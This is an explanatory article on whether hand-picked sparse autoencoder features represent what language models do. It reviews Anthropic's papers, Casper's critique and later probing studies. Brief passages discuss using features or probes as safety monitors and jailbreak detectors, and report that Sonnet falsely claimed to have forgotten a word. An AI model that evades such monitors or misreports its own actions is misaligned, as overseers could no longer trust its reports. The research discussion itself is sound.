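# The streetlight effect in interpretability: whether the features researchers show represent the model

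## What the streetlight effect is and how features are extracted

The streetlight effect is people's bias toward searching where it is easiest to look, whether or not what they want is likely to be there. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. He tells a policeman that he lost them in the park but is searching here because this is where the light is.

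The joke goes back at least to the 1920s, and social scientists have borrowed it since at least 1964, when Abraham Kaplan wrote of "the principle of the drunkard's search". Noam Chomsky has used it sympathetically, as a fair picture of science, which can only look where there is some light. Searching under the lamp does no harm by itself, but it becomes a problem when someone who has searched only there makes claims about the whole park.

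This mistake is easy to make in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, because some parts of a model are far easier to read than others. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits the researcher Stephen Casper with the term "streetlight interpretability", which means studying AI systems only under the conditions that make them easiest to interpret. It links this to the habit of basing an argument on a few convincing examples. A later review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), still lists "cherry-picked" achievements among the field's problems.

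Much of the argument concerns the sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks a model's internal activity into a very large number of "features". Researchers then publish a selection of these features, each with a description of what it seems to mean. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the method a popular tool.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called the activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to understand the layer is to take one neuron at a time, collect the text on which it fires, and look for what that text has in common.

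Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The classic example in image models is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

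The usual explanation is superposition, in which each concept is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer of 512 neurons could hold only 512 concepts if each needed its own neuron. But a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so the layer can hold many more concepts than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. This works only because most concepts are rare, so few are present at any one token and their patterns seldom overlap. Arabic script, for instance, accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the small model's training text. Bricken and colleagues found that the neuron that tracked it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Since a passage is rarely in two languages at once, these languages can share a neuron with little interference.

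Superposition is still a hypothesis, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says it is unclear whether the idea is fundamentally right or merely useful. Superposition also can't be the only reason neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues trained models so that only one neuron fired at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

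Their small calculation shows why training can favour a neuron that responds to more than one kind of context. In it, four kinds of context are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token there, but must split it evenly among three tokens otherwise. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the second neuron because its loss is lower. The group stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one kind of context, and instead decomposed the activations of models that were already trained.

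### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units. Call the activation **x**, a list of *n* numbers. The encoder subtracts a learned offset, multiplies by a matrix with *m* rows, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*, and adds a second offset. The result is *m* scores, one per feature. A step called ReLU then sets every negative score to zero, and the scores that survive are the feature activations **f**. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction (a list of *n* numbers), adds up the results and puts the first offset back:

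$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small, averaged over billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes the network to use few features and keep their activations small. In the 2023 paper, every feature direction has length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic follow-up, drops that rule and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without this weighting, training could shrink the penalty simply by making activations tiny and directions very long.

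An invented example shows what the arithmetic leaves behind. Let **x** = (4, 2, 1), set the offsets to zero, and give the autoencoder four features:

- A, with direction (1, 0, 0)
- B, with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- C, with direction (0, −0.6, 0.8)
- D, with direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0)

For simplicity, the encoder here uses the same directions as the decoder, though a real encoder learns its own weights. The scores are 4 for A, 2 for B, −0.4 for C and −2 for D. ReLU sets the negative scores, C and D, to 0. The decoder computes 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 1.2, 1.6). The true activation minus this reconstruction is (0, 0.8, −0.6), so the squared error is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6, and the loss is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

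The leftover could be noise, or it could be a fifth concept that the autoencoder never learned. A feature E with direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), firing at strength 1, would rebuild **x** exactly and bring the loss down to 0.7. But at a λ of 2 or more, any firing of E would add more penalty than it removed error, so this example would not push training toward learning E. The penalty also lowers the strength of the features that do fire. Even at λ = 0.1, the loss is slightly lower if A fires at 3.95 rather than 4. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it does real damage in practice.

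The autoencoder's loss has no term for meaning. The autoencoder gives each feature a direction and a strength, and a person or another language model labels it afterwards, usually by reading text on which the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for the interpretability they want. A feature in this sense is a unit that the autoencoder learned, which may or may not match anything the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls these units "latents" because researchers already use "feature" for several different ideas.

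### The two Anthropic papers

The 2023 paper studied a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. This was about the simplest language model that the researchers felt they did not understand. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of public text, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, but most of the analysis concerns a single run with 4,096. Because the model had only one layer, the researchers could trace a feature's effect on next-token predictions almost directly, which is much harder in a deep model.

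"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The researchers trained three autoencoders on activity halfway through the model, in the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The autoencoders' training data included no images and none of the user-and-assistant conversations that Anthropic had used to fine-tune Sonnet.

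| Autoencoder | Features | Dead | Live, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, main run | 4,096 | 4% | 3,900 |
| Templeton and colleagues, small | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, large | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Dead features are those that never fired on a large sample of text (100 million examples in the first paper and 10 million tokens in the second). By this definition, about 12 million of the "34 million features" are working ones. In the 2023 run, another 292 features fired on fewer than one example in a million. The later analyses exclude both these and the 168 dead features, a total of 460 out of 4,096.

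### What a selective report can hide

A paper can show only a small fraction of 12 million live features, and the obvious ones to leave out are those that make no sense. In the 2023 paper, almost none of the very rarely firing features were interpretable, and the researchers suspect that these features are an artefact of training the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect exhaustively, so they mostly wrote prompts about a topic and looked at which features fired. This is a sensible way to find a feature for deception, for example, but a poor way to find one for something nobody thought to write a prompt about. Choosing by eye has the same weakness even when the researcher is scrupulous, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that it can lead to unintentional cherry-picking. Estimating how common uninterpretable features are requires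 random samples and interpretability scores, because a selection of good examples can't show this.

A feature can also match its concept closely when it fires strongly but poorly when it fires weakly. For the Arabic-script feature, one of the best in the 2023 paper, 98% of the tokens it fires on strongly are Arabic script, compared with 25% of those it barely fires on. This is a loss of specificity, the share of firings on which the concept is present, and a display of the top twenty examples would not reveal it. Bricken and colleagues point out that strong firings matter most because they move the model's predictions most. Their argument for this is solid in a one-layer model but, by their own account, looser for deep models.

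The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a different meaning in each dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who saw only one of these datasets would have had grounds for a confident label.

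The neuron was typical. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. When they replaced neurons with randomly chosen directions, both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for randomly drawn sentences. The study covered a few dozen neurons and directions and no sparse autoencoders, so its percentages don't carry over to features. But it does show that a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a direction means one thing.

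The autoencoder also learns no feature for some concepts that the model represents. Even honest sampling from the learned features can't reveal these missing features. Templeton and colleagues found them by starting with known concepts and looking for the matching features. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but they could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest autoencoder. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah calls the rare missing features "dark matter", a phrase that other researchers have since applied to reconstruction error.

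Missing features and reconstruction error overlap but are not the same. Reconstruction error is the true activation minus the rebuilt one, which was (0, 0.8, −0.6) in the example above. A missing feature may contribute to this error, but so may shrinkage, or structure that doesn't take the form of straight directions. A missing feature may also leave no error if other features cover for it. Templeton and colleagues (2024) note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City without a dedicated feature. The error is easy to overlook in demonstrations because it can still contribute to the model's output. When Templeton and colleagues force a feature to a chosen strength to see how Sonnet's behaviour changes, they alter only the rebuilt part of the activation and leave the error as it was, so whatever the features failed to capture still helps produce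 the fluent output.

Finally, researchers choose which behaviours and prompts to present. They do this before anyone looks at a feature, and the choice also affects studies that use no autoencoder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the word "streetlight" for this kind of selection. It says that researchers who trace how a model carries out a task have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes the job look easier than it is. Attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. The 2024 paper includes a prompt about Kobe Bryant and a state capital for which the intermediate steps show up clearly as features. The paper calls this example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the same analysis mostly found features of the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

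## Showcased features: the critics' case and the authors' answer

Stephen Casper published *EIS XIII* in May 2024, on the same day that Anthropic published "Scaling Monosemanticity". He called the paper "full of brilliant experiments" but said it had fallen short of his expectations. He objected that it relied on illustrative examples, "streetlight demos" and cherry-picked proofs of concept. He thought these were useful for science but didn't show that sparse autoencoders help engineers find and fix a model's problems better than existing methods.

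### Casper's ten predictions

On May 5, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might do and gave each a probability. The Manifold prediction-market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list. The last column gives Casper's own verdicts.

| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
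| Have people judge by eye whether the text that activates a feature makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its features and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that running a model through its autoencoder removes abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
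| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appears in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a fault that does not appear in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits, rather than edits suggested by looking at the features | 5% | No |

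A researcher can do everything marked "Yes" with hand-picked features. The seven things marked "No" are harder to do by showing a good example, and for four of them Casper also wanted the autoencoder to beat a simpler technique.

He gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to it. The paper gained 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points for the three things it did and lost 1 point for the seven it didn't, for a total of −0.74.

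Casper's score equals the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected, here 3 − 3.74. If the outcomes were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven harder things would appear. Anthropic may also never have tried the things the paper omitted. The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper was disappointing, and the list is more useful as a statement of what would have impressed a sceptic.

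One of the paper's case studies is an example of what Casper meant by a streetlight demo. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it replied that it had. They looked at the features that were active just before this answer, found one for internal conflict, and set it to twice its maximum activation. Sonnet then revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. This is decent evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. But it comes from one prompt, and the researchers chose the feature after seeing what was active.

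When a commenter asked Casper whether steering of this kind was already a practical task, he replied that a better experiment would be to choose the edits in advance, perhaps from an earlier paper on model editing, and then use an autoencoder to make them. He also wanted a comparison with other ways of changing a model's behaviour, but granted that a fair one would be difficult because an autoencoder takes so much computation before the first edit.

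The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a narrower worry about the four features that open the paper's results. They respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. He noted that three of the four concern physical objects and that the fourth is also clear, and he called selection effects an obvious danger. It is easy to tell whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, but much harder to tell whether it involves deception, the kind of concept that matters for safety.

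Casper's most serious charge was that Anthropic's presentation misled people. He thought general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" oversold what the examples showed, and he complained that the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions. In his view, Anthropic's publicity had led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved, and seemed to have led to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm a16z told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did.

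Commenters answered that a16z was responsible for its own false claim. They pointed out that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had said publicly that much remained to be done. Casper agreed this was basically fair, but still expected that sweeping claims contributed to the misconception. The memo predates the 2024 paper, so at most it reflects how people had read earlier work.

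### What the authors had already conceded

Both Anthropic papers state that their examples were selected. Bricken and colleagues describe the features they examined most closely as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They chose features for contexts that a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script or strings of letters that could be DNA, so that they could measure how closely each feature tracked its context. No simple program recognises text about fantasy games, so a feature for that topic could not be checked in the same way. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation for the Arabic feature was 0.74.

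The easy cases also allowed much stricter tests than reading a list of top examples. For each of these features, the researchers checked its specificity and sensitivity, its effect on the model's output, and whether a single neuron would have done the same job. They also looked for the feature in a second model they had trained from a different random start. The Arabic features in the two models had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers present these results as an existence proof, and argue separately that the typical feature is interpretable.

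Cherry-picking is acceptable when the goal is to show that a kind of feature exists. One well-tested example is enough, and being easy to test is a good reason to choose it. It is a problem only if someone uses the same example as evidence about the other 4,095 features.

Templeton and colleagues take the same position. They chose their first four features to have straightforward interpretations, so that another model, Claude 3 Opus, could reliably score about 1,000 activations of each. They state that the four aren't meant to be representative. They are more cautious about the features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and distinguish between knowing about lies and lying. They write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". In one experiment they made Sonnet produce hateful text by forcing a feature to 20 times its maximum, but they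 add that this doesn't mean the model would do so normally.

Both teams also admit that they have no good way to tell whether an autoencoder has worked. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to optimise and tried a measure of total information, but it didn't generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They relied instead on several signs, including manual inspection, how often features fired and reconstruction error. The 2024 paper says, in a passage headed "Inability to Evaluate", that there is no clear ground truth to aim for. This makes the selection problem worse than in most of machine learning, where a poor method eventually scores poorly whatever examples its inventors choose to print.

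The 2024 paper does include one comparison with a simpler method, the linear probe. A probe is a direction in activation space that researchers fit to labelled examples of a concept. For a few features, Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same small sets of examples they had used to find the features. They subtracted the model's activity on examples without the concept from its activity on examples with it. They could not interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them most. Steering with the probes also mostly failed, even where steering with the feature had worked.

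This evidence favours the features, but only when the researchers had already found a feature of interest and the probe had very few examples to learn from. The researchers leave open whether the advantage matters in practice, and say they haven't rigorously compared their features with other steering methods.

The caveats answer the accusation that the authors passed off selected examples as typical ones. They don't rebut Casper on practical usefulness, because the authors agree with him. The complaint about presentation is still partly valid. "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features" is true if it means that some features are interpretable, but many readers will take it to mean that features generally are, and most of them won't see a caveat deep in a very long paper. The papers can't show whether the team's motive was safety washing, although a company that wanted only good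 publicity would have had little reason to print so many disclaimers.

Some of Casper's commenters thought he was asking too much. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models at all, since people could reasonably have expected it to work worse there. Independent researchers couldn't have run that experiment. This is a good defence of the paper, though Casper had never said the work was worthless. Another commenter wanted to see whether forcing the sycophancy features up or down would change the model's score on a benchmark for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). That test would have needed fairly few resources.

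Mowshowitz also thought Casper's standard unreasonable, and expected most of the missing achievements within a year. The Manifold question was whether at least eight of the ten achievements would happen by May 26, 2025, for a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved "no", and since three had happened at the start, at most four of the other seven followed.

### Choosing the task first

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test much like the one Casper had asked for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that use jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards).

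They chose this task partly because they thought autoencoders might help with it. An ordinary linear probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to do this and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including unseen jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on those from other sources.

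No single feature matched this, even on the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted the familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones. Probe performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Some of the information that helps a probe generalise was therefore in the reconstruction error, which no feature captures.

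The cause of the failure is unclear. The autoencoder may have missed important concepts or learned them badly. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect set of features could do worse than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues list both possibilities and say that a mix is likely. This experiment and negative results from other groups persuaded them to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they didn't conclude that the method was useless.

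A single task could be a bad choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They imagined a practitioner who already has five ordinary classification methods and adds a probe built on features. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and only then sees its score on separate test data. This guards against another kind of cherry-picking, in which trying many autoencoders and keeping the one with the best test score can make the method look better than it is.

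With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have picked the feature-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favour features. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. Features did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, the feature-based probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

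A sensible label can mislead. The autoencoder had a feature automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms", which scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, on the same kind of measure as before. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Templeton and colleagues had found that their Golden Gate Bridge feature fires in several languages, but that was one feature, for a famous landmark, in a different model.

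Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak comparison can make features look successful. When they read features only at the last token, the features beat ordinary methods on just 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for features on one biology-related dataset, using each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues also read features across the whole prompt, the share rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary methods were still using only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7% when they too were given a good way to use the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues say they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times in this way, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

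These two studies are not fully independent. They share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both rely mainly on one public family of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model. Neither study tested Anthropic's own features. Still, results from 113 tasks are hard to attribute to chance, and the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims that features are better for detecting a concept the user can name.

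### Known and unknown concepts

Naming the concept in advance may be what puts autoencoders at a disadvantage. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results concern tasks in which the researcher already knows what concept to look for, such as harmful intent or basketball players. Steering also starts from a known concept. In a study by Wu and colleagues that they review, prompting a model to mention a given concept worked better than turning up a feature. That study is fairly close to the experiment with predetermined edits that Casper wanted.

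Peng and colleagues think these losses are easy to explain. The autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so they can't carry more information about a concept than the activation does, and a probe with enough labelled examples can use the activation directly. Prompting works well for steering because developers train models to follow instructions.

Peng and colleagues see autoencoders succeed in tasks where the concept is an output. For example, a researcher might ask which concepts in a news headline predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it predicts clicks. A probe for surprise doesn't help someone who hasn't thought of surprise, but an autoencoder supplies a long list of candidates. Peng and colleagues also don't rule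 out using autoencoders for known concepts, and cite some newer positive results there.

The distinction fits the failures well. The evidence for the successes is weaker, because the paper describes only two in detail, and Movva, one of its lead authors, also led the work on headlines.

Both negative studies offer some independent support, because their researchers made useful discoveries by browsing features. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, a flaw any probe could have exploited. They fixed it before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many labeled correct. In a sample, the vote of three language models differed from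 25% of the labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues object that logistic regression could expose the same errors. But they found this out after they already knew what to look for. The single feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. This supports Peng and colleagues, though two datasets are too few to show that autoencoders are generally better at discovery.

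Casper's remedy also works for discovery, since a researcher can fix the question in advance and leave the answer open. The headline task has a built-in check, because researchers can test whether a concept predicts clicks. A list of the concepts a model uses to add two numbers has no such check, and any concept without a readable feature would be missing from it.

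## Is the typical feature interpretable? Random samples and their limits

In both papers, Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the typical feature is readable, and they found features much more readable than neurons. It is harder to say how much of the model's activity is readable, because that depends on whether one counts features, firings or the strength of the firings.

### The tests against neurons

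For the 2023 paper, one of its authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a mix of features and neurons without knowing which was which. Each score reflected how confident he was in an explanation of the unit, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fit the text on which the unit fired and the output tokens the unit promoted.

Judging a unit only by its strongest activations can hide its other meanings. Bricken and colleagues had done this in their earlier work, so this time they divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn scored each sampled interval against a single explanation for the whole unit. The work was slow, and he scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about two and a half per unit.

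The median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 "quite interpretable", though they called this threshold very subjective. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

At least half of the feature intervals were therefore well above the threshold, but a median doesn't show how many fell below it. The scores also came from a single judge, who had helped write the paper. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since he could guess that a unit firing almost entirely on Arabic script was a feature rather than a neuron. Still, the gap between 0 and 12 is probably too wide for bias to explain.

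The team also tested more features with automated interpretability. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

In another test, Claude used a feature's explanation to predict whether the feature made a given token more likely in the model's output. It averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. If Claude had worked out some of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have needed to work out 48% of them to score 74%, and 16% to score 58%. By this rough measure, the explanations were about three times as informative for features as for neurons, but still left about half of the answers for features to chance.

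Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the explanations and made the predictions. The features were again significantly more interpretable on average, and also more specific. The researchers inspected 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

Together these tests are good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons. But neurons are a weak baseline, since researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons were so hard to interpret. The 2023 paper's stronger claim, that features are also "quite interpretable in absolute terms", depends much more on Jermyn's scores.

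### Rare features and dense features

The 2023 tests reasonably left out the 168 dead features, but they also left out 292 extremely rare ones, almost all of which were uninterpretable. If 90% of the remaining 3,636 features were readable, counting the 292 as failures would lower the readable share of live features to 83%, a noticeable drop that still leaves most of them readable.

Equal weighting can be much more misleading. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features, of which 900 are readable and 100 are not. Each readable feature fires on one token in 100, and each unreadable one fires on one token in 10. An average token has 900 × 0.01 = 9 readable features active and 100 × 0.1 = 10 unreadable ones. About 90% of a random sample of features would be readable, matching the autoencoder as a whole, but readable features account for only 9 of every 19 firings, or 47%.

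Real autoencoders do have features that fire this often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. Its figures for one late layer imply that about 100 of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features are this dense. A random sample of 100 features would usually include one of them or none, but together they account for at least ten of the features active on the average token.

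Dense features could be a by-product of training the autoencoder. To test this, the researchers removed from the model's activations all the directions that the dense features covered, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model.

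Some dense features have understandable functions. They track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, or affect how spread out the model's predictions are. But Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are a noisy mixture of rarer ones.

A few dense features seem to change meaning from one passage to the next. One pair appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers amplified such features and asked a language model which side of the pair the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other passages.

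If this reading is right, such a feature has a definite function but no fixed label, so it would fail an ordinary interpretability test. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes the related objection that ranking methods by the share of features people can explain from their activations already assumes that each feature has one meaning. A low score might then mean that the model doesn't work that way, rather than that the autoencoder is bad.

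### What weak firings do to a label

The choice of what to count also matters within a single feature. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the blogger Robert_AIZI objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". He accepted that the feature corresponds to the bridge when it fires very strongly, but estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of its firings are that strong. According to Anthropic's own scoring, the text on a typical firing is unrelated to the bridge.

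He also noticed that Anthropic displays examples from evenly spaced intervals of strength, much like those in Jermyn's test. This ensures that weak firings appear, but it can greatly underrepresent them. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire 1,000 times at strengths from 0 to 11, with 900 firings in the lowest of 11 equal intervals and 10 in each of the others. Its label fits all 100 of the stronger firings but none of the 900 weak ones.

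| What gets equal weight | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|
| Each interval of strength | 10 of 11, or 91% |
| Each firing | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Each unit of activation | 600 of 1,050, or 57% |

The last row uses the midpoint of each interval, so the weak firings add up to 900 × 0.5 = 450 and the stronger ones to 600. All three percentages correctly describe the same feature. EleutherAI, which develops open-source tools for automated interpretability, instead draws its examples from deciles, ten groups with equal numbers of firings. This gives each firing nearly equal weight.

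Anthropic again argues, as it did in 2023, that strong firings matter most. Templeton and colleagues add some evidence that weak firings don't matter much. Setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction substantially worse. They also suggest that weak firings may still fit a feature's interpretation, because activation strength might represent the model's confidence, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks.

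This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to explain what drives the model's output. It works less well for using a feature as an alarm. Robert_AIZI's example was a system that shuts down an AI when its "code error" feature fires too often. The alarm would keep going off for things that aren't code errors if the threshold were low, and would miss some real errors if it were high.

In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Joel Burget called the features "leaky" because they fire on irrelevant text and fire unexpectedly weakly on relevant text. He thought they were trustworthy only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few firings reach. The interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom replied that the cause might be messy information in the model rather than a bad measuring tool, and that finding out which would be valuable.

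Weak firings are one reason to distrust a name based on top examples. Another is that a neuron can seem to mean different things in different datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. They suggest this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each. When annotators saw a pattern in a list of the top ten sentences, an average of 6.8 sentences fitted it for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

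The recommended remedy is to test a label on several datasets. The first four features in the 2024 results pass a demanding version of this test, since they also respond to relevant images even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. This kind of illusion is therefore unlikely for those four hand-picked features.

### When the concept is present but the feature is silent

Even a feature with perfect specificity may miss its concept. Sensitivity, or how often a feature activates when its concept is present, is harder to measure because the researcher first has to find text containing the concept without relying on the feature.

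In July 2024, Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each of the four showcased concepts. They found too few snippets relevant to the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse that concept. For each of the other three, the showcased feature did not fire anywhere in most of the snippets with the highest relevance ratings. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about the growth of axons (nerve fibres), nor did the tourist attractions feature fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

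When a showcased feature failed to fire on its concept, other features sometimes did. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired in every highly relevant snippet on that topic, and another tended to fire near the word "brain" where the showcased feature didn't. The researchers concluded that several features may together represent a broad topic, so the sensitivity of one feature is a poor guide to how well the whole autoencoder captures it. But they couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept with a combination of interpretable features.

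When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, the cause might be a bad label rather than a gap in what the feature detects. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature had fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how often the feature fired on the new text. They applied this method to a Gemma 2 autoencoder with about a million features.

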